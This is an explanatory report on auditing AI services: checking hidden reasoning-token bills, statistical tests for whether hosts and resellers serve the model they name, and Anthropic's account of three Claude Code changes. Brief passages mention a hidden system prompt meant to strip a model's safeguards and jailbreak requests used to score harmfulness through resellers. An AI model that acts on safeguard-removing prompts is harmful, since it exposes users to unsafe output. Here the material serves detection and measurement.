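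The high score on general questions is partly due to the data. About three-fifths of those examples had between 500 and 1,100 reasoning tokens, so there was little variation to predict. The mathematics examples varied much more, with a fifth below 2,000 tokens and another fifth above 10,000. The medical examples also varied little, with about three-fifths between 500 and 1,200 tokens. Guessing 800 every time would have come within 33% for roughly half of them, so PALACE's 59% is only a modest improvement.

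PALACE is more accurate on totals because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. A customer who spent $100,000 on hidden reasoning could start to suspect an overcharge at about $6,700 for mathematics or $13,600 for medicine, the size of the predictor's own error in each case. These figures are for one of the better versions. The version built on the smallest Llama model had a 55.8% error in the medical total, which would make it useless for this purpose.

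The accuracy of the totals also depends on the customer's questions resembling the test data. A much cruder network, which used only the lengths of the prompt and answer, estimated the totals to within about 2%, but its average error on a single answer was 87% in both mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues think the network had memorised the overall distribution of lengths in each dataset. Guessing the average length for every answer would similarly give a good total for that dataset, but a bad one for a set of much harder questions. PALACE's totals may be accurate partly for the same reason, and a customer with unusually hard problems could see a large discrepancy even when the provider has billed correctly.

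The predictor would also go out of date. The old examples no longer show what is normal if a new version of the model reasons more briefly or the customer chooses a different effort setting. PALACE learns how much a model usually writes, which may be more than the task needs. If the model was already long-winded when the provider released the sample, the predictor's estimates will include the extra length.

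### What the provider and the auditor have to supply

CoIn requires the provider to do extra work for every answer that a customer might later dispute, whereas PALACE requires the provider to release data for each model, after which it does not have to take part in individual audits.

| | CoIn | PALACE |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's part | Fingerprints and a Merkle tree for each answer; replies to the auditor's requests | A sample of complete reasoning from the model |
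| Auditor's part | Chooses the embedding model, checks the proofs and scores the sample | Trains the predictor and compares its estimates with the bills |
| Training data | Genuine and artificially padded reasoning, which can come from open models | Genuine reasoning from the audited model, by subject |
| Exposure of the customer's hidden reasoning | A small share of the tokens and a larger share of the block embeddings | None |
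| Result | A pass or a flag for one answer | An estimated count for one answer, and a total for many |

CoIn requires more trust in the auditor than PALACE does. A CoIn auditor sees fragments of reasoning that the provider considers confidential, and the customer must accept a verdict based on material that only the auditor and the provider have seen. With PALACE, a customer who has the trained predictor could in principle run the audit alone, because it uses only the prompt, the answer and the bill.

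However, PALACE requires prompts paired with complete reasoning and answers, which providers may be even less willing to release because competitors would want them for distillation. A small sample would be of limited use to competitors, but it would also be a weaker basis for predictions across many subjects. Wang and colleagues list PALACE's dependence on a small release from the provider as a limitation and suggest using more varied or validated data.

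Their paper also compares the two designs directly, and CoIn performs worse, with between 38% and 63% of its results counted as correct. The comparison is hard to interpret because CoIn inspects evidence about one answer and was not designed to predict a length. Its errors are mainly missed padding and false accusations.

### Evidence from the audited party

Nobody outside the provider holds a record of hidden tokens, so an auditor has no outside source to check the provider's claims against, whereas an accountant auditing a company's cash can ask the bank for the balance.

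In CoIn, the provider computes the fingerprints and builds the tree. The auditor can confirm that the provider has not changed the tokens since committing to them, and that the sampled tokens look like reasoning relevant to the answer. But the provider chooses what text goes into the tree, and the auditor has no independent evidence that the model generated it. In PALACE, the provider supplies the examples from which the predictor learns what length is normal. Wang and colleagues require that these examples be verifiable as output from the provider's own model, but verifying this is itself difficult.

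Hoque and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that providers could heavily overstate their token counts and still pass CoIn, PALACE and the statistical test by Artola Velasco and colleagues. They concluded that a count is trustworthy only if it rests on evidence the provider does not control.

This is a serious problem for catching a provider determined to cheat. It matters less for catching mistakes, because no one has prepared the evidence to pass an audit. Mistakes in AI billing are also better documented than fraud. If a fault doubled the reported reasoning tokens, CoIn could detect that the bill did not match the commitment, and PALACE could show that a month's total was far above its estimate. Either result would give the customer a reason to ask for a correction, which the usage figures alone would not.

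*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a prototype that tries to tie the token count to the computation. It is designed for services in which an agent's requests pass through an intermediary before they reach the model. The agent software, the intermediary and the provider sign records as each request passes between them. An auditor then checks that every request the provider accepted has exactly one receipt, and recalculates the bill. The provider must also show that the billed usage, including hidden reasoning, came from running the named model on that request, using either attested hardware or a cryptographic proof of inference.

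Proofs take time to produce, so TokenProv lets the provider commit to the necessary data immediately and generate the proof only if there is an audit. In a test with eight requests, this cut the delay from 1.20 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. With signed receipts, the system handled between 94% and 107% of the normal volume of requests across five models. A signature takes much less computation than a proof, but on its own it only prevents the provider from later denying what it reported.

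### No sign of commercial adoption

No commercial provider appears to have adopted CoIn, PALACE or a comparable audit of hidden tokens. According to their current documentation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer summaries and encrypted reasoning, neither of which lets a customer verify a token count. In November 2026, Du and colleagues still described users as receiving bills "with limited evidence of which calls incurred their charges". *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026), a survey of research on tokens as economic units, treats verifiable accounting as a problem for researchers to solve. The approaches it lists include Merkle trees and pricing that gives providers less reason to misreport.

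The designs suggest why providers have held back from adopting them. An honest company that adopted CoIn would take on extra work and sometimes have to reveal confidential reasoning after a false alarm. One that adopted PALACE would have to publish samples of that reasoning. In return, the company would get a certificate that a dishonest rival might also obtain. Sun and colleagues hope that providers would run CoIn voluntarily to demonstrate their integrity while keeping their reasoning hidden. That would be more attractive if large customers or a regulator began to ask for it.

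Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, told a computing conference in Changsha on 20 November 2026 that the agency would improve standards for token metering and billing, according to 第一财经's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026). Common standards could settle what counts as a billable token and how providers should report it, but customers would still need a way to verify the number of hidden reasoning tokens.

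## Testing whether a host serves the open-weight model it names

Anyone can hold a copy of an open-weight model, so a customer who doubts a host can run the genuine model and compare its answers with the host's. Nobody outside a provider has a record of its hidden tokens to check against. Auditors of resellers, which sell access to closed-weight models, also have no copy of the model to use for comparison.

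The comparison has to be statistical, because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. The software normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Some hosts let a customer ask for greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token. But when Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) sent 100 questions to several hosts with this setting and ran the same two small models on their own machines, the outputs never matched exactly. This is probably because calculations on graphics chips (GPUs) are not perfectly repeatable and hosts use different software.

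### How the test runs

An auditor, who may be the customer, goes through five steps:

1. Download the weights from the developer's official release and run them at a known precision. This copy is the reference model.
2. Choose prompts, ideally ones that resemble the customer's own work.
3. Decide how often the test may flag an honest host, and set a threshold to match.
4. Send the prompts to the host and save the answers.
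5. Compare the answers with what the reference model would write, reduce the comparison to a single number, and flag the host if the number exceeds the threshold.

The auditor has to set the threshold before looking at the answers, because someone who has already seen them can nearly always find a threshold that makes the host look guilty.

A model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, and these probabilities together form a distribution. The test starts with the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the host's answers come from the same distribution as the reference model's. The auditor rejects this assumption only if the answers would be very unusual for an honest host. The chosen false-alarm rate determines how unusual they have to be.

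The test's power depends on how much the substitute differs from the named model, what share of requests the substitute answers and how many answers the auditor collects, so the auditor cannot set it directly. Passing a test with low power is very weak evidence that the host serves the model it names.

### Asking the model and reading its style

The easiest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put such questions to four models, 500 times each, and to 8-bit versions of them. The models named their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but not their size or precision. Asked about those directly, they were right less than 5% of the time and often refused or made up a figure. A provider can also make a model give a false name. At best, asking might expose a host that had switched to another company's model without taking care to hide it.

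A text classifier is a small model that learns from labelled samples to recognise which model wrote a passage. In earlier research, classifiers identified the right model about 98% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the candidates were a larger and a smaller model from the same series. Cai and colleagues tested whether classifiers could recognise quantization, which is harder. They took four models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, made two 8-bit versions of each, and collected 10,000 training answers from every version. They then trained four kinds of classifier to tell each 8-bit version from its original. All 32 classifiers scored between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

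Exam scores were not much better at detecting substitution. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher than the original, 33.2% to 29.6%. A customer would need many runs to measure such small differences reliably. Cai and colleagues also found that a determined provider could defeat checks that use well-known questions.

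### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a standard statistical one: deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. Their test needs only text, several answers to each prompt from the host and several from the reference model. It measures the gap between the two samples with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

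MMD = average *k*(reference, reference) + average *k*(host, host) − 2 × average *k*(reference, host)

Here *k* measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues used a simple measure based on the number of positions where the two answers have the same token or character. Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 30% of positions, two host answers match at 34%, and a reference answer and a host answer match at 28%. The MMD is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

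Chance usually keeps the MMD from being exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large it gets when the host serves the right model. The auditor can estimate this by pooling the two samples, splitting the answers at random into two new groups and recalculating the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If the original MMD is higher than 95% of the shuffled values, the host fails the test, which has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

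Gao and colleagues tried this on five models. They used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article, and took ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against changes that included 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and watermarking, which marks text so that its source can be detected later. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit precision from 32-bit. In a harder version of the task, which compared characters rather than tokens, the test detected a switch to a different model every time unless both were Llama models. For two such pairs, its power was about 75%.

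In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) across nine commercial providers and four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The eleven that failed were all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents.

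At the survey's 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 31 endpoints would be expected to fail by chance. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the genuine weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. But the survey could not establish what caused the differences, and it is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about these companies' current services. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that the company did not know about the research before publication.

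In later, less encouraging experiments, Cai and colleagues applied the test to 8-bit versions of several models. On the smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. It did better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the detection rate fell to about 5%. This matched the false-alarm rate, so the test flagged a dishonest host no more often than an honest one.

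### Ranking one answer per prompt

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the auditor asks the host for one answer to each of 100 prompts. This covers more prompts on the same budget than asking for ten answers to each. Most of the computation runs on the auditor's own machine, where the reference model generates 100 answers to every prompt. The auditor then finds where the host's answer ranks among them.

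The ranking of answers depends on how unlikely their tokens are under the reference model. At each step in an answer, the model ranks all possible tokens by probability, with the most likely at rank 1. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made up entirely of rank 1 tokens scores zero. If the host's answer scores higher than 83 of the 100 reference answers, its position in the ranking is 0.83.

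When the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so about ten of the 100 positions should lie in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. A substitute that often chooses tokens the reference model considers unlikely will have too many positions near 1. To measure the unevenness, the auditor sorts the *n* positions from smallest to largest, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

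ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

The fraction inside the sum is where the *i*-th position would be if all the positions were evenly spaced. A large ω² means the real positions are far from even, and the host fails if an honest host would produce a value that large less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. A test that flagged 5% of hosts at random would score 0.05. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test scored 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, and the MMD test scored 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63. Neither test was much use against 8-bit versions, where the rank test scored 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13. The rank test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt meant to remove a model's safeguards, scoring between 0.86 and 0.90.

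The researchers also ran both tests on live hosts, and the results mostly agreed. The exception was Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, which the MMD test flagged every time and the rank test flagged in 19% of trials. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so the answers no longer lined up with the reference. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

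Both tests compare distributions, and a host can produce many different texts that fit the same distribution. *DiFR* (2025) points out that re-running a request with the same random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices, leaves much less room for variation. The auditor needs to know the seed to do this.

### Log probabilities from the host

When a host returns log probabilities, the auditor can feed the same text to the reference model and compare the two sets of numbers, which should be nearly identical if the weights are the same. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only check, sensitive enough to detect quantization or a minor version change.

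Running the same weights can still produce some unexplained differences in log probabilities. In one test, the log probabilities of the early tokens varied when one model ran on two types of GPU and with different serving software. Hosts also process many customers' requests together, which can shift these values further.

Many services return too little information for tests that rely on log probabilities. In March 2025, DeepSeek and OpenAI gave log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. Anyscale, Hugging Face and Google's Vertex AI gave five, Together gave one, and Amazon Bedrock, Nebius and Mistral gave none. A host can also stop returning log probabilities at any time.

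### Why honest hosts differ from one another

A host can run the right weights and still produce a different distribution of answers, for example because it uses a different temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one makes unlikely tokens appear more often. Some hosts exclude unlikely tokens, penalise tokens that have already appeared, or add a default system prompt. Most hosts do not document these choices, and some do not apply the temperature the customer requests.

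An auditor who compares such a host with a single reference may mistake ordinary settings for a substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore uses a broader null hypothesis, that the host runs the named model in one of many reasonable configurations. The test relies on the fact that a setting such as temperature affects all of a host's answers together, whereas substituting another model on one request in ten produces a few odd answers among many normal ones.

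### How API-TAIL counts outliers

The auditor sends 200 different prompts, collects one answer to each, and runs every answer through a local copy of the named model to compute each token's surprisal. Surprisal is the token's log probability without the minus sign, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal.

Some prompts naturally lead to more surprising text than others, so a high total does not prove much. But the model's probabilities also show how much surprisal to expect at each position if the model itself were writing, and how much this should vary. The typicality score of an answer is:

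*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(sum of the variances)

If an answer has a total surprisal of 33, the expected total is 20, and the variances add up to 16, then *z* = (33 − 20) / 4 = 3.25, which means the answer is 3.25 standard deviations more surprising than expected.

The auditor does not know the host's real temperature, so API-TAIL estimates it. It calculates the scores at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which their sum is closest to zero. In one set of experiments, the true temperature was 0.5 and the average estimate for honest answers was 0.498. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the estimate rose only to 0.567. The adjustment removes the shift that all the answers share but leaves the unusual scores of individual answers.

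API-TAIL then counts the answers with a score above 3. If the scores followed a normal bell curve exactly, 200 honest answers would contain 0.3 of these outliers on average. Real scores don't follow the curve exactly, so the auditor finds the threshold by simulation. The auditor runs the local model on other prompts in 16 to 19 configurations that vary in temperature, cut-offs, penalties, system prompts and precision. For each configuration, the auditor finds the number of outliers that an honest batch exceeds no more than 5% of the time. The highest of these numbers becomes the threshold, which was between five and eight in the experiments.

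Both the adjustment and the full set of probabilities mattered. With the temperature fixed at 1, power fell to zero in three of the four experimental settings, because the threshold had to allow for every honest temperature at once. When the researchers used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the most that any service in Cai and colleagues' survey returned, power on long answers from one model fell from 69% to 8%. The most informative tokens are those to which the named model assigned very low probabilities.

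### API-TAIL on 26 honest endpoints

Mei and colleagues used OpenRouter to test hosts of two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. They classified 26 endpoints as honest based on the hosts' own information and a short test of whether the endpoints applied the temperature setting. They collected answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and answers of up to 400 tokens with each host's default settings.

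To measure how often the test would catch a dishonest host, they simulated such hosts by mixing answers from other models with answers they had generated by running the genuine model on their own machines. The table shows the results for the two main substitutes, which were the previous release of the Qwen model (Qwen3.6-27B) and a cheaper Gemma model. Each audit used 200 requests.

| Model and answers | Highest false-alarm rate | Power, 5% substituted | Power, 10% substituted | Power, 25% substituted |
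|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The false-alarm rates are more impressive, since the auditors did not know the hosts' settings. The 6.9% rate comes from a single endpoint, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 1% at 23 of the 26 endpoints. An audit cost less than $0.16 in host charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. But the customer needs a GPU that can run the named model, which is a much greater obstacle for the largest open-weight models than for these two.

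A power of 33% means that two out of three such hosts would pass. At a substitution rate of 10%, the other model writes about 20 of the 200 answers. The threshold for short Qwen answers was seven, so the host fails only if at least eight answers are outliers. If none of the genuine answers are outliers, at least eight of the 20 substituted ones must be, and many answers from a close relative of the named model are not. Doubling the audit to 400 requests raised the power from 33% to 62% for short Qwen answers, and from 69% to 93% for long ones.

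Less similar substitutes were easier to catch. Across all 16 combinations of substitute and setting, the median power against 10% substitution was 99%.

The test had little or no power to detect long answers from the same substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, when they came from the developer's own platform. Power was zero when 10% of the answers were substituted, with either 200 or 400 requests, and only 7% when a quarter came from the older model. When another company ran the same model, the test detected its long answers 69% of the time. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a test that detects a substitute on one host will detect it on every other.

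API-TAIL is also the wrong test for a customer worried about precision, because its list of honest configurations includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights. Hosts with 4-bit weights almost always passed on short answers, but one host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

Mei and colleagues also ran adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests on the short answers, with thresholds that allowed for the same range of honest configurations. Neither test detected any 10% substitution by the main substitutes. This comparison is harsh, since the designers of both tests assumed that the auditor knew the host's settings, but it is still relevant because customers usually don't know them.

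### Tests that developers publish for hosts

Some developers now publish tests to check how other companies run their models. A bad host harms the developer's reputation, since users may blame the model. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, found that many complaints about benchmark scores came from hosts using the wrong settings. But settings did not explain the wide differences it also found between its own service and others. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users may be unable to distinguish "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations".

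Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* concentrates on tool calls, in which a model asks software to do something such as search the web. It sends 4,000 requests to a host and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service. Precision here is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. The test combines them into one score:

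F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Repeated runs of Kimi K2 Thinking on Moonshot's own service agreed with each other 76% on average, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. On 15 November 2025, nine of the 11 hosts it tested passed. NovitaAI failed with 72.2% and Chutes with 68.1%. For an earlier Kimi K2 model with a pass mark of 80%, ten of 12 hosts passed, while Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. Moonshot chose the pass marks by judgement and did not calculate a false-alarm rate, so a score just below the pass mark is weak evidence against a host.

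The test also checks whether each tool call follows the required format. On the earlier model, Moonshot's service had a perfect score, but four hosts scored between 71% and 73%. Ordinary software faults probably explain the gap. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the genuine Kimi weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The engineer traced the failures to three faults in how the software formatted conversations and read the model's output. After the engineer fixed these faults, 76% of the tool calls were valid. The model still sometimes called tools that the request did not offer, which Moonshot's service prevents with an extra component that vLLM lacked.

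Moonshot has since replaced this test with a broader one, released with Kimi K2.6. The new test first checks that the host enforces the right settings. It then covers image reading, tool calls, coding and problems from a mathematics contest. The contest problems require long answers, which can expose damage from quantization that short questions miss. A full run took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

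MiniMax, another Chinese developer, publishes a similar test for its M2 models, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss* page links to a guide for checking whether a host runs the company's open-weight models correctly. A customer can run a test like Moonshot's original one without the weights, because the developer supplies the reference answers. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a public version of that test, uses the 2,000 requests that Moonshot has released. These tests are good at finding faults that a host would want to fix. But hosts also have the released requests, so a customer who suspects deliberate substitution needs prompts that the host has not seen.

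### What to do when a host fails

A failed test shows that the host's answers differ from the reference by more than chance would normally explain. It does not identify the model that wrote them or show that anyone intended to deceive. The answers also may not be worse. Gao and colleagues compared coding scores with MMD and found only a moderate correlation, with MMD explaining about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap.

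The chance that a host that fails a test is dishonest also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose that five of 100 hosts replace 10% of their answers and that a test detects such hosts 69% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag three or four of the dishonest hosts and about five of the 95 honest ones, so most of the flagged hosts would be honest. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, API-TAIL's highest for long Qwen answers, nearly all of them would be dishonest.

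The customer should first look for mundane causes, such as formatting differences. Anyone could see the missing space on Hugging Face's service by comparing a few answers. The host's documentation may also mention a system prompt or quantization. In 2024, Together disclosed that it quantized models, and Fireworks disclosed that it sometimes reused stored answers. If nothing explains the result, the customer can repeat the test with new prompts, more requests and the same false-alarm rate. Testing a second host also helps, because if both hosts fail in the same way, the fault may be in the customer's reference copy.

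The next step is to send the evidence to the host, which can check things the customer cannot. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics contest, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported scores ranging from 93.3% at several hosts to 36.7% at CompactifAI, with Microsoft's Azure at 80%. CompactifAI openly sells compressed models, which probably explains its score. A Microsoft employee said Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request had run at medium. Customers who requested high effort had been getting the right model but less reasoning than they asked for. Microsoft updated the software, and within a week Azure's score was 93.3%.

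## Checking closed models: resellers, rerouting and silent changes

Customers don't have a copy of a closed-weight model, so they need another source of genuine answers for comparison. They can check a reseller by sending the same questions to the developer's official service and comparing the results, but they can check the developer only by comparing its service's current answers with earlier ones. Both references are weaker than a copy of the weights, because the official service may change between tests and old answers only record how a service used to behave.

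### Unofficial resellers in published research

People in China, Russia and Iran cannot use OpenAI's service directly, and many researchers elsewhere find official prices high. Unofficial resellers offer models under the same names, without the regional limits and often at a lower price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs and defines them as services that sell access through their own account with a supplier, get around the developer's regional restrictions and do not document where they send requests. This excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing.

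The researchers started with papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 2,113 papers that came with code, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the same web addresses and expanded the list to 17 services and 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

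Zhang and colleagues audited three popular services, which they call A, E and H, and tested eight models at each between September and December 2025. Six were closed models from OpenAI and Google. The other two were DeepSeek models, for which the researchers also used the developer's official service as the reference.

The largest differences were in medicine and law. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical licensing questions correctly on the official service, but only about 37% at each of the three resellers. Its score on a legal test was 40 to 43 percentage points lower at the resellers. In competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower at service A than on the official service. Service E's scores in mathematics and science averaged only 2.6 points below the official ones.

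Resellers can also distort safety research. The researchers sent models harmful requests designed to get around their safeguards and scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. With one of these methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on the official service and about 0.67 at the resellers. A researcher who tested it through a reseller would have reported Google's model as safer than it was.

### How fingerprinting identifies a model

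Low scores show that a reseller's service differs from the official one, but they do not identify the model behind it. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the model with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool from earlier research by other authors. Fingerprinting works because models have recognisable patterns in how they answer.

The auditor first sends a fixed set of carefully chosen questions to many known models and converts each model's answers into a list of numbers, its fingerprint. The auditor then puts the same questions to the suspect service and looks for the closest fingerprint in the collection. The measure of closeness is the Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to longer lists. For fingerprints *a* and *b*, it is:

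*D* = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …)

An endpoint fails if the closest fingerprint belongs to a model other than the one it advertises. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed. Another three matched the right model but were more than 25% further from its fingerprint than the official service was.

| Model sold | Closest fingerprint | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | A and E |
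| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason first | A and H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A and E |

In the first four rows, which cover six endpoints, the reseller seems to have been saving money. The four cases in the last three rows are harder to explain that way, because the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale. The reseller may have sent requests to whatever model it had available, or closely related models may have fingerprints that are easy to confuse.

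### Why a match is not proof

Zhang and colleagues write that a match "supports but does not prove" which model answered. They tested fingerprinting on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three honest and three with a known substitute. It wrongly flagged the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. If the same false-alarm rate applied to the resellers, we would expect fewer than one of the 24 endpoints to fail by chance, so the 11 failures are strong evidence that something was wrong at several of them. But the honest endpoints covered only three of the eight models, which did not include GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini.

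Fingerprinting detects a substitution more reliably than it identifies the substitute, because some fingerprint in the collection will always be the closest, even if the model that answered is not in the collection. For GPT-5 at services A and E, the closest fingerprint was that of GLM-4-9B, but the resellers' answers were 20.9 and 23.5 away from it, while the official service was 13.1 from GPT-5's reference fingerprint. Those two endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 in competition mathematics, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B would probably have done much worse. They seem more likely to have used a model outside the collection or an altered version of GPT-5.

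As a second check, the researchers ran Gao and colleagues' two-sample test, using answers from the official service instead of a local copy. It found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. In the trial with known endpoints, this test missed 18.67% of substitutions, more than three times as many as fingerprinting. Neither method can rule out a close enough imitation.

Even a correct fingerprint match does not establish what the seller intended. Zhang and colleagues attach this caveat to their term "deceptive model claim", which they use when a service claims to sell one model but its fingerprint matches another. Resellers often change suppliers, and one that buys from another intermediary may be no more able to check the model than its own customers are.

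### The right fingerprint with the wrong answers

Gemini 2.5 Flash's medical score fell by more than half, but its fingerprint was correct at all three resellers. An auditor who checked only fingerprints would have missed the most serious failure in the study.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the genuine model but turned off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. However, the two-sample test showed no difference between the resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash and the official one on competition mathematics, where a lack of reasoning ought to show most clearly. The researchers also mention badly chosen settings, shortened inputs and hidden changes to the prompt, any of which could leave the fingerprint unchanged.

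The three resellers also failed in nearly the same way. On the medical test, each matched the official service's answers on 49.57% to 49.65% of the questions. Three unrelated services would be unlikely to have such similar scores by chance. They may have shared a supplier or mishandled the test's requests in the same way, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how far accuracy fell. Service A charged the official price for the model it sold as GPT-5, which matched GLM-4-9B, and about seven times the official price for its Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers say this refutes the idea that expensive resellers are more faithful, but 24 endpoints at three services are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

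### Three changes to Claude Code

Customers who buy directly from a developer do not have to worry about a reseller's suppliers, but the service can still change. In early 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Models |
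|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less, added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately and announced it in the product. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and in the company's tests, medium effort gave only slightly worse results. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the new default, and many found the agent less intelligent. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

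The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. By then, the provider no longer had the conversation in its store of recent input and would have to process all of it again. Claude Code was supposed to shorten that input by dropping the old reasoning once, but a bug made it drop the reasoning again on every later turn. The model continued its task with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness and repetition. The altered conversations also no longer matched the stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

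The third change was an instruction to the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task required more, and to write even less between actions. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but both Opus models did 3% worse on one test in a broader set run during the investigation.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce them. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug from its engineers, who needed more than a week to find the cause. Customers could hardly have done better, since they could not read Anthropic's code or run every test that it could.

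### What 6,852 session files could show

One user analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files to find out whether the agent had deteriorated. That many files are enough to measure changes in behaviour, such as how often the model reads a file before editing it or repeats work it has already done. The bug would have shown up in such measurements, since Anthropic listed repetition and odd tool choices among its symptoms.

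The files are much weaker evidence of the cause. Without the model's full reasoning, an analyst has to infer from its behaviour whether it thought less. Lower effort and lost reasoning could both make an agent careless, and the two overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. The user's work may also have changed over the same period, because projects usually grow larger and more complicated. One user's sessions, however many, cannot show what happened to other users.

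A drop in the quality of an agent's work is also poor evidence that the developer has replaced or degraded the model. Anthropic says its API and the systems that run its models were not affected. This fits the rest of its account, in which all three changes altered what Claude Code sent to the model: an effort setting, an instruction to discard old reasoning, and a longer system prompt. Customers who called the same models from their own software would not have sent these. But outsiders could check Anthropic's statement only if they had saved API answers from before and during those weeks.

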